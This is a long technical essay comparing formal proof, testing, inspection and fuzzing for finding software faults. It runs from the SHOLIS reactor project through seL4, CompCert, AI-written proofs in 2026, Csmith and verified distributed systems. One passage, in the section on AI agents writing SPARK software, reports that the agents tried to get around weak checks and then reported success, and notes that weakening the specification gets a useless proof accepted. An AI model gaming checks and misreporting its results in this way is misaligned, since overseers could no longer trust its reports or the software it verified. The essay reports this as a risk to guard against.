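*Specification proof* checks the specification for internal flaws before any code exists. About 70% of the 150 or so proofs on SHOLIS were precondition proofs, which establish when an operation has a defined outcome. Suppose the reactor specification contained two rules: trip when at least two sensors read above 160 bar, and keep running when at least three read below 160. If two sensors read 150 and two read exactly 160, neither rule applies, so an attempt to prove that the rules cover every case would fail at this case.

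The same attempt exposes contradictions. If one rule says the reset button always cancels a trip, and another says the plant must stay tripped while two sensors read high, no system can satisfy both when an operator presses the button while two sensors read high.

The precondition proofs on SHOLIS exposed 32 faults. Eleven were contradictions, and seven were missing cases. In four, the specification did not record what had happened earlier, such as whether the operator had already made a selection. In four more, it omitted what should happen to some variable. The last six were consistent rules that described the wrong behaviour. A proof cannot detect such faults by itself, but the engineers noticed them because they had to work out exactly what the mathematics meant. Part of the benefit of specification proof therefore comes from the close reading it requires. The engineers wrote most of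 these proofs by hand, giving the main steps, and a colleague reviewed each one.

*Code proof* compares the program with the specification. For each critical routine, the engineers wrote down what the routine may assume when it starts and what must be true when it ends. A tool then generated *verification conditions* from the code, which are logical statements that must all be true for the code to meet that description. For the averaging program, one of them would amount to "whenever the average is 160 or less, fewer than two readings are above 160". This is false, so the attempt to prove it would fail and reveal the fault.

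SHOLIS produced about 9,000 verification conditions. About 3,100 concerned functions and safety properties, and the other 5,900 were needed to show that the program could never divide by zero, overflow a number or read outside a table. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000. The engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool, and argued informally for a few that depended on missing descriptions of hardware or repeated an earlier proof by symmetry. The automatic tool needed a lot of computing, and the team advised that "a big computer is far cheaper than the time of the engineers using it".

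### What each phase found

The table lists four of the phases intended mainly to find faults. The last column is calculated from the totals of 330 faults and 19 person-years.

| Phase, in rough order | Share of all faults | Share of all effort | Faults per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification proof | 16% | 2.5% | 9 |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Code proof | 5% | 4.5% | 1.7 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 3.3 |

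Specification proof and unit testing found about the same number of faults, but unit testing took ten times the effort. Specification proof and code proof together took 7% of the project's effort, or about 16 person-months. Code proof also found faults faster than unit testing, although the team had already done much of the unit testing when most of the code proof began.

While the provers worked on the Z specification, an independent team at Praxis analysed it to write about 300 pages of system tests. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. King and colleagues attribute the difference to how deeply the provers had to understand the text. This count is a little unfair to the test writers, because their job was to produce tests, which would find faults when run. The comparison with review is more telling, because both the developers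 and the independent team had formally reviewed the specification before the proofs started and missed these 50 faults.

The fault counts in the table depend partly on the order in which the methods were applied, so they do not give a reliable ranking. The specification proofs came first, when the most faults remained, and King and colleagues accept that this may partly explain the proofs' success. If code proof had come before unit testing, it would have found some of the faults that unit testing found. The team checked a sample of these faults and confirmed that code proof should have caught them too.

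King and colleagues' figures also favour proof because they leave out the effort of writing the Z specification, which Praxis would have written anyway. Writing it took another 5% of the project's effort. A company that adopted Z only to do proofs would have to count that effort, and the rate would fall from nine faults per person-month to about three, which is level with the system tests and still more than three times the rate of unit testing. The provers were also experienced mathematicians and software engineers who had worked with formal methods for several years, and a company that had to train such people would pay more.

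The largest gap is that nobody analysed how serious the faults were. The descriptions King and colleagues give suggest that the methods found faults of different sizes. Code proof mostly found rare overflows and similar errors, which would have caused trouble only in unlikely circumstances. Unit and integration testing found faults that could have shown up in realistic use, including some in two small but critical calculations. The proof tools could not have caught those because they could not reason precisely about rounding. Unit testing may therefore have improved delivered reliability much more than its 0.9 faults a month suggests.

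Code proof found one important fault that the earlier tests had missed. While trying to prove that certain conditions always hold in the main loop, the engineers found a path through the program that broke one of them. A developer then went to the test installation and put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons. Random tests might also have found the fault if their profile had included that sequence of buttons.

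The system tests did well because the faults they found often came from the English requirements or from mistakes in translating them into Z. No amount of code proof would find these faults, because it takes the Z specification as correct.

### Where the proofs stopped

The team could not prove everything. One procedure in the middle of the program needed a 315-line description, and a full description of the scheduler, which calls everything else, would have been at least ten times longer. At the scheduler's level, they therefore proved only the most important properties, such as the safety ones. The program also used device drivers that had no formal specification, so the proofs rest on stated assumptions about them. The team fully proved only the SIL 4 parts against the specification, but they proved that no run-time error could occur anywhere in the program, because a crash in an unimportant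 part would also stop the alarms.

That proof also let the engineers switch off the compiler's own checks for such errors, which made the program fast enough. But the proof did not cover the compiler. The team found a fault in its optimiser and turned the optimiser off. The compiler also produced code that reserved memory while the program ran, which the project's rules forbade, so an engineer wrote a script to look for this in the machine code. The team calculated timing and memory use separately and backed the calculations with tests. For these reasons, King and colleagues expect testing to remain important.

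The SHOLIS figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, and the 500 pages of specification proofs do not show how often the system would miss an alarm. Praxis would have needed statistical tests to estimate this. For a claim of 10⁻⁴ per demand, at one minute per test, these would have taken 32 days of machine time, plus the work of building a realistic generator of wind, ship movement and button presses. This is small compared with the project's 19 person-years.

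### Inspections

King and colleagues compare proof with testing and give no separate figures for reviews. The best-known figures for reviews come from Michael Fagan of IBM, who published them in 1976 with a description of how to run an inspection. Four people, including the author of the code, study the material separately. They then meet under a trained moderator, where one of them explains the code piece by piece and they record errors without discussing repairs. The author then makes the repairs, and the moderator checks them. Fagan insisted that managers should not use the results to judge programmers, because people would then stop pointing out errors.

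Fagan compared a team that inspected part of an operating system with a team that held informal walk-throughs of similar code. The inspected code showed 38% fewer errors in the seven months after unit testing, and the programmers' coding productivity was 23% higher, including the time spent on inspections. In a separate commercial program of about 4,400 lines, inspections caught 82% of all errors found, and no errors turned up in the acceptance test or in six months of use.

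He also tried adding a third inspection after unit testing. The design and code inspections saved 94 and 51 hours of work per 1,000 lines. The third took 20 hours more than it saved, presumably because the earlier steps had left too little to find. This is the same ordering problem as in SHOLIS, but here its effect was measured.

Fagan recommended reading about 125 lines of code an hour when preparing for an inspection and 150 an hour in the meeting. For a team of four, that is about 59 person-hours per 1,000 lines. At this rate, inspecting the 27,000 lines of SHOLIS would have taken about ten person-months, almost exactly what the code proof took. The proof showed that the code was free of a whole class of run-time errors, which no inspection can do, but inspectors could have questioned the rounding calculations, the drivers and the requirements.

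Later industrial figures were larger. Glen Russell reported in 1991 on inspections of 2.5 million lines of telephone software at Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian company, and calculated that each hour of inspection saved 33 hours of later maintenance. Inspectors found about one defect an hour, and a defect that a customer reported took about four and a half working days to repair, so the saving is the time needed for one such repair. The figure is right only if customers would have run into every defect the inspectors found. Edward Adams's data from IBM suggest that most would never have troubled anybody, so the real saving was probably much smaller. Inspection may still have been worthwhile, because it would have saved as much time as it took if just one defect in 33 would otherwise have reached a customer.

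Both sets of figures come from people who promoted inspections within their own companies, and Fagan's comparison involved only a few programmers. The figures are consistent with the Maryland experiment, in which experienced readers did better than testers.

### Proving a whole program

The SHOLIS team proved the parts they thought mattered. Two research projects went further and proved the complete behaviour of a substantial program.

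seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Its proof establishes that the C code does everything the formal specification requires and nothing it forbids. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Gerwin Klein and the others who did the work reported in 2009 that about nine of the 20 years went into tools and libraries that another project could reuse. The remaining eleven are still five times the 2.2 person-years they spent designing and writing the kernel. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need about six person-years of proof.

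The proof that the C code matched the detailed design exposed about 160 bugs in fewer than 9,000 lines. Testing and early use had found only 16 of them, though that testing was not the kind that a safety standard would require. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct.

CompCert, a C compiler, removes one of those assumptions for programs compiled with it, because its proof establishes that the machine code behaves as the source program allows. It would have been useful to the SHOLIS team, which had to switch off its optimiser. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes in verifying large software. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, estimated in 2009 that it had taken about three person-years to write the 42,000 lines, in the proof language now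 called Rocq. About 14% of those lines were the compiler itself and 76% were proof, so each line of compiler needed a little over five lines of proof.

CompCert cost less per line than seL4 largely because Leroy wrote the compiler in the proof language, where it is easiest to reason about. The seL4 team had to reason about C, with its pointers and direct control of memory. A project that can choose its language at the start will therefore spend much less on proof than one that inherits old code.

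Costs like these make sense for programs like seL4 and CompCert, which are fairly small, change slowly and serve many different products, so many users can share one proof. Statistical testing is hard to apply to them because a kernel or a compiler has no single operational profile. Statistical testing suits the reactor trip better, because its operational profile is reasonably well known and a longer program needs no more tests than a shorter one.

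### Proofs that AI models write

Most of the labour in seL4 went into writing proofs, which a computer then checked. The checker rejects any invalid step, no matter who wrote it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* argues that this makes language models unusually well suited to writing proofs, since the checker will catch their mistakes without a person having to read the result. Several projects in 2026 have tested this argument on ordinary software.

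The largest project comes from Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. It started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs random tests on open-source libraries. Each test uses a small program, called an entry point, that passes arbitrary bytes to the library and watches for a crash. The project turned the expected result of such a test into a theorem that, for every input under 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this succeeded for 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks.

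The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no sample could come near covering them. The proofs cover every one, and because they concern the compiled machine code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They are also very long. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the total at 180 million lines, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines for a single program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof for each instruction, and more for each line of C, which usually compiles to several instructions. No team of people would write proofs in this style, but machine-written proofs can be wasteful because only a computer reads them.

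Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

These bugs do not give a fair comparison of proof with random testing. Google's machines had been testing these libraries for a long time, so the bugs that random testing finds easily were already gone. Random inputs must have triggered most of the remaining bugs very rarely. That rarity gives little protection to a library that reads files from the internet, because an attacker chooses the input. In a reactor, where nobody chooses the pressure readings, many such faults would contribute almost nothing to the failure probability.

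The proofs assume that each program is a single thread, with all its libraries built in and a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. OpenNET lists concurrency, libraries loaded at run time and hardware faults as risks outside the proofs. EconoTimes adds that the proofs cover only the chosen entry points, and that Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove. Where Claude repaired a bug before the proof, the theorem holds for the repaired version, not the one people had installed.

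A theorem of this kind uses the same pass/fail criterion as the random test, which is that the program does not crash. Like memory safety, this criterion applies to every program, which is why Claude could use it on 123 libraries, but it does not catch faults like the averaging one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is mainly about cyberattacks, for which memory errors matter most, and its case is stronger there than it would be for control software.

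Two smaller parts of the project did address whether results were correct. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression method zlib follows its published standard. In the other, it wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter conforms to a formal description of Python. Python has no official formal description, so the researchers checked this one by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the differences were known borderline cases. The proof checks the code against the description, and the random tests check the description against the real world, which is the step where the SHOLIS system tests found so many of their faults.

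### Signal and Python

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system proved that the machine code of Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has certain secrecy properties. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read old messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes three parts of the system: an agent that writes specifications with human guidance, a formal model of the processor's instructions, and a team of agents that write proofs in Lean, a proof language similar to Rocq. Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the specification that people have approved.

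The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that only people check. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement, gives the proof length as "over three million lines", so proof length is an imprecise measure. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news article, reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to check only about 1% of the code base.

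The proof depends on this one per cent, and a mistake in it could leave the proof valid but worthless. Inspecting its 26,000 lines at Fagan's rate would take about 1,500 hours, or ten people for four weeks. The engineers made one sensible check by putting two old, already repaired bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a checked proof that the copy was insecure. That would have been impossible if the specification were too weak to tell good code from bad, but two known bugs are still a small test of 26,000 lines.

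The proof covers a harness for conversations between two people, not the whole of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The proof also assumes, as proofs about encryption generally do, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy the functions of CPython, the standard program for running Python, line by line into Lean. Before anyone attempted a proof, they tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs. An agent that had not written the copy then had to accept the work. By 9 November the agents had finished 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, in 613,318 lines.

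The work led to 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways ordinary Python code could crash the program or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the copies, and the evidence that a copy matches its original is statistical. If a copy goes wrong on one input in a million, tens of thousands of tests will usually miss it. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects avoid this weakness by working directly on the machine code, which requires much longer proofs.

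In a 2026 project, AI agents also wrote and verified new security software in SPARK, the language of SHOLIS. The software included a chat client and the protocol that protects web pages. The prover discharged 49,280 verification conditions, more than five times as many as on SHOLIS, and the people in charge spent 20 to 40 times less on supervision than comparable hand verification would have needed. As on SHOLIS, only selected parts were proved to compute the right result, while the others were proved free of run-time errors. Tests with known answers, trials with other programs and human review of the specifications found some defects that the prover had missed.

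That project also had a problem that SHOLIS's engineers did not, because its agents tried to get around weak checks and then reported success. The easiest way to get a proof accepted is to weaken the statement being proved, since a checker will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. Companies that use agents for this work have to prevent them from changing the specification, as DeepMind's approval step does. They also have to trust the proof software, which sometimes has bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests on a verified program exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean software underneath it.

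### The prices side by side

The cost of writing proofs has clearly fallen a great deal, but the size of the drop is unknown because no project has proved the same property of the same program both ways. The seL4 proof establishes complete behaviour, while most of the Anthropic theorems establish only that a program does not crash. "A few weeks" is calendar time and leaves out the computing bill and the earlier work on tools and processor models. For seL4, that earlier work took nearly half of the 20 years.

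The cost of deciding what to prove has not fallen in the same way. It is close to zero when the goal is to prove that the software will not crash. For SHOLIS, the specification accounted for 5% of the project, on top of the work of gathering 4,000 requirements, and the system tests still found mistakes in both. If proof becomes nearly free, most of the remaining faults in a safety project will probably lie in requirements, hardware and assumptions about the plant. Engineers can look for these through review and through statistical tests whose oracle does not come from the specification used in the proof.

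In the table, an asterisk marks a cost that cannot be compared with the person-months and person-years in the other rows. Only the four SHOLIS rows cover the same program and use the same accounting. The last row repeats the cost of EDF's statistical tests, the only work listed here that produced a failure probability.

| Work | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SHOLIS, specification proof | 6 person-months | about 50 faults found |
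| SHOLIS, unit testing | 57 person-months | about 50 faults found |
| SHOLIS, code proof | 10 person-months | about 17 faults found; no run-time errors possible if the tools and compiler are right |
| SHOLIS, system tests | 22 person-months | about 70 faults found, many of them in requirements |
| Fagan's inspections at IBM | 59 hours per 1,000 lines of code* | 38% fewer later errors than with walk-throughs |
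| seL4 | 20 person-years, 9 of them on reusable tools | 8,700 lines of C match a complete specification; about 160 bugs found in the C code |
| CompCert, 2009 version | 3 person-years | compiled code behaves as the source allows |
| Anthropic and Theorem | a few weeks* | no crashes from 239 entry points for inputs under 64 MB; hundreds of bugs found |
| AlphaProof Code | four weeks* | secrecy properties of one Signal harness |
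| EDF's relay tests | £50,000 to £70,000* | fewer than one failure in 100 demands, for the tested profile |

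## Bugs found later in tested, reviewed and proved software

In project records, methods applied later find fewer faults because earlier methods have already removed the easy ones. Searching finished software avoids this problem. If outsiders use the same tools to search programs that different teams have tested, reviewed or proved, any faults they find are ones that each team's methods missed. The evidence is also easy to check, since a bug report usually includes an input that anyone can run.

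A search that finds no faults is weak evidence that a program has none, unless the same search finds many in similar programs. Most searches cover compilers, file-reading libraries and databases, because their code is public, so the results apply only indirectly to control software.

### How a fuzzer works

The commonest search method is fuzzing. Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and LibFuzzer start from a few example files, called seeds, and a version of the program with added instructions that record which branches run. They then repeat four steps:

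1. Pick a file from the collection.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a few bits.
3. Run the program on the changed file and record the branches.
4. Keep the file if it reached a new branch, or ran a known one noticeably more often. Otherwise throw it away.

A checking tool such as AddressSanitizer stops the program when it detects a memory error, so the fuzzer can treat a crash as a failure and needs no other oracle.

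Suppose a program reads a file further only if its first four bytes are exactly right, and checks them one at a time. Four random bytes are all correct about once in 4.3 billion tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets the first byte right after about 256 tries at that byte, detects a new branch and keeps the file. It then needs about 256 tries for each remaining byte, or about 1,000 in total. If it also picks at random which of 100 bytes to change, it needs about 100,000. But if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, getting one byte right doesn't reach a new branch, and the fuzzer again needs billions of tries.

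### What the next bug costs

Google has fuzzed its own and open-source software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, report that this found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. To study how much adding machines would help, they used over four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the clock, so that a six-hour run on one machine counted as 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, so the same results would take more computing in practice.

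By this calculation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to reproduce crashes that took one machine almost six hours, but each doubling of the machines adds only about the same small number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google stops finding bugs on 25,000 machines, rents 100 times as many for a month, and finds and repairs five critical bugs. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines for a month to find at most five more.

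Fuzzing, like any testing, finds the frequent faults first. Suppose a program has one bug that a random input triggers once in 1,000 tries, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds about one more bug and roughly halves the combined failure probability of the bugs that remain. Reliability can therefore improve in proportion to machine time, at least for the kind of inputs the fuzzer generates, even when the falling rate of new bugs makes fuzzing look unproductive.

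The data reach the equivalent of only a few thousand machines, so the figure of 250 million is a long extrapolation. The pattern is not always smooth either. On the network traffic analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In a three-month run on the XML library LibXML2, coverage unexpectedly entered a second phase of faster growth. A fuzzer that has stopped making progress may need only one lucky input to reach a large unexplored part of the program.

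### Estimating what is left to find

A tester can estimate the chance that the next input will make the program do something new. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many species in a forest they have missed. In fuzzing, a "species" can be a path through the program.

If an input is the only one in the run to follow its path, that path would have been new had the input come last. The share of such inputs therefore estimates the chance that the next input follows an unseen path. This share, the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs, is the *Good-Turing estimator*.

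Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images, and saw no crash.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen exactly once | Chance that the next input is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

After 24 hours, the fuzzer needed an expected 1.3 million or so inputs, or about 15 minutes, to find its next new path. It had found an estimated 98% of the paths it could reach, and six more days added only two percentage points, so stopping after a day would have been reasonable.

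An input that triggers an undiscovered crash also counts as new, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance of a crash, though not a very tight one. If the inputs had been independent draws, the formula for clean runs would put that chance below 4 × 10⁻⁸ at 99% confidence, about 20 times lower than the estimate. Böhme's estimate has the advantage of showing how much of the program's behaviour remains unexplored, including behaviour that could be wrong without causing a crash.

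The estimator can be badly wrong when testers count branches or blocks of code instead of whole paths, as they often do. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the hundredth input enters a rarely used region and runs about 1,000 new blocks. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Instead of counting blocks, they count the inputs that reached at least one block no other input reached, which gives 3 in 100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, their version had one-fifth of the error, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted one-seventh as much time.

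Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier discoveries, so its chance of hitting a particular bug rises during the run, and an estimate based on earlier inputs may be too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that correct for it. Even a corrected estimate covers only the inputs this fuzzer can make from its seeds. The figure of 8 × 10⁻⁷ is therefore not a failure probability in service, because users don't send damaged images in the same proportions as the fuzzer.

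### Random programs for compilers

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used the same method to look for bugs in both tested and proved software. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, and spent three years testing 11 compilers with those programs.

Yang and colleagues used voting as their test oracle. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, but the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers handle 52 more in different ways. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding these behaviours. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, so the compilers'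 errors were more independent than those of two teams that both average the sensor readings.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 new bugs found with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which meant they had to be fixed before the next release. Every compiler tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Csmith broke each commercial compiler within a few hours.

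GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding random programs to these suites barely increased line, function or branch coverage, yet the programs found bugs that the suites had missed. The bugs depended on unusual combinations of features in code that the tests had already run, which is further evidence that code with high test coverage can still have many faults.

Turning off the optimiser, as the SHOLIS team did, helped but did not avoid every compiler bug, because 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared at the lowest optimisation setting.

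CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, did much better. Csmith found six bugs that made it produce wrong code, all in the front end, which first interprets the C program and which the proof did not yet cover. In one, CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number in a comparison, although unsigned numbers cannot be negative. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction, so the proof was valid for a processor without that limit. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected the oversized numbers, so these bugs did not silently produce wrong code.

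Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and found no bugs in its proved optimisation passes, the stages where the other compilers had many. The developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and by early 2011 the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

This is strong evidence for proof because the same tool found hundreds of bugs elsewhere. The comparison is not perfectly matched, since CompCert is much smaller than GCC or LLVM, and Csmith did not generate fractions, strings or recursive functions. Still, Airbus has gained from the proof in practice. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that using CompCert improved the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%.

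### Proved distributed systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even if servers crash or messages go missing. This is notoriously hard to implement correctly. The researchers read the code, ran tests and used a fuzzer that duplicated, reordered or dropped messages and made disk operations fail, and they found 16 bugs.

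| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | It did not require a server to ignore repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program |
| Interface with unproved code | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

Most of the interface bugs came from simple misunderstandings of the software's environment. Verdi's code relied on one read from the network returning a whole request, although the operating system may deliver it in pieces. Chapar's code was written for a reliable network but used a type of message that can get lost or arrive twice. Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, which defeats the purpose of keeping several copies. One of the crashes was in code that a tool had generated from the proved part. That code ran out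 of memory when a recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

IronFleet shows how a specification can be too weak. Its code ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. If the same change had been made by accident, an application that relied on the feature could have processed a customer's payment twice. The developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider the feature part of the guarantee, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. Both positions were reasonable, but a user who read only that the software was "verified" would not know about the disagreement.

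The specifications, tools and interface code that contained these bugs usually totaled only a few hundred lines, so engineers can concentrate their tests there. Fonseca and colleagues built a test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They designed it after finding the bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of new ones.

They also examined bug reports for mature distributed systems without proofs and found many faults in the protocols themselves. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques, given the same resources. He is right that the study cannot show which method is most effective for the same effort. The proofs took a lot of expert work, and nobody knows how many protocol faults that effort would have removed through testing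 and review. But his objection does not undermine the finding that proof removed this class of fault.

### A compression program and two cryptographic libraries

AI agents have since repeated the experiment at much lower cost. In 2026, ten of them wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression program zlib, and proved it in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. Two functions that copy the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compressed format.

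*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, so that the code did not look proved, and had a Claude agent attack it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105.8 million runs, and tried 48 handmade files modelled on known attacks. It found no memory errors in the proved code.

It did find two bugs outside the proofs. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to a very small number, and the program then writes far more data than fits. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this, and every version of Lean 4 up to that date had the bug. The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had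 no proofs. That code used the size written in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several billion gigabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Faults also turned up inside proofs and specifications. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 security flaws in two partly proved cryptographic libraries from Cryspen. Nine were in code without proofs, including a byte-order mistake that caused real decryption failures in Signal. Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), the firm Kobeissi works for, then reported two bugs in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard and one in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at 16 across six projects, including false proofs and unsound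 axioms (starting assumptions that let a prover derive false statements).

Each firm in this dispute has a reputation at stake, but an outsider can check a specification for errors against the published standard. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replies for Cryspen and accepts that documentation must state exactly what the company verifies, against which specification and under which assumptions. Cryspen began revising its documentation.

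### The DynamoDB bug

DynamoDB is an Amazon database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Before an engineer formally modelled its design, the team had reviewed the design and code, run long stress tests, and simulated lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The engineer had also written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions.

According to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), the engineer then learned TLA+, a language for describing designs mathematically, and wrote a model of the replication and recovery procedures, all in a couple of weeks. A model checker running on ten machines explored the model's possible sequences of events. It found that a sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with ordinary processing, could lose customers' data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. The engineer was convinced that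 more reviews and tests would not have found the bug. The model checker later found two other serious bugs in different algorithms.

Tests missed the bug because they were very unlikely to produce the 35 steps that caused the loss. If each step were a choice between two equally likely events, and only one sequence caused the loss, a random test would hit it about once in 34 billion tries. Exhaustive testing of every sequence of up to 34 steps would also have missed it.

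In a system as large as Amazon's, rare events still happen. S3, another of its storage services, was already handling 1.1 million requests a second at peak in 2013. At that rate, an event with a probability of one in a trillion per request would happen about every ten days.

The model described only the design, so a programmer could still have implemented it wrongly. The Amazon engineers also knew no practical way to model some kinds of breakdown, and relied on other techniques for those. For example, a brief slowdown can make customers' computers repeat their requests, and the extra load slows the service further. The service breaks no rule in the design, but customers can't use it.

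### Where the remaining faults are

In these cases, proof removed nearly all faults of the kinds it covered but left mistakes in specifications, in models of the outside world and in unproved code. Many of these mistakes were easy to trigger, for example with a duplicated message or a 156-byte file, so tests found them quickly. Testing and review left faults that need long or unusual sequences to trigger them. Proof and model checking can find these faults because they consider every sequence. The bugs that the Anthropic and Theorem proofs exposed are further examples of such faults.

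The essay *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* names the two kinds of mistake. A *spec-implementation gap* exists when the code does not do what the specification requires, and proof can close it. A *world-spec gap* is an error in the specification itself, which a proof of the code cannot detect. For example, a reactor specification that required the average reading would have a world-spec gap, which statistical tests with an independent oracle could expose.

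Sampling cannot find every weak specification. No test of IronFleet would have revealed its missing requirement, because the program behaved correctly. Fonseca and colleagues found it by reading, then demonstrated it by deliberately breaking the program and showing that the proof still passed. They turned this into a method called *negative testing*, in which a tool automatically disables parts of the program and reports any change that the verifier accepts. It works like mutation testing, but tests the specification instead of the tests.

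How much deep faults matter depends on how often the software runs. A fault that causes one failure in a trillion demands is negligible in a reactor trip system that receives one demand a year. In a flight control program that reads ten inputs a second, the same fault would cause about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, 36 times the aviation limit. No feasible test would find it, but a proof might. For software that attackers can reach, *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) argues that testing can make systems work well enough in common cases to sell, but cannot make them secure against today's attackers.

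### Can anyone check a claim of verification?

The programmer Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that claims about proofs are harder to check than claims about bugs. Anyone can check a bug report by running the input it gives. To check that software is "formally verified", somebody has to read the specification, the model of the machine and the assumptions, and trust the prover. The claim also covers all inputs, so one mistake in any of these can invalidate it.

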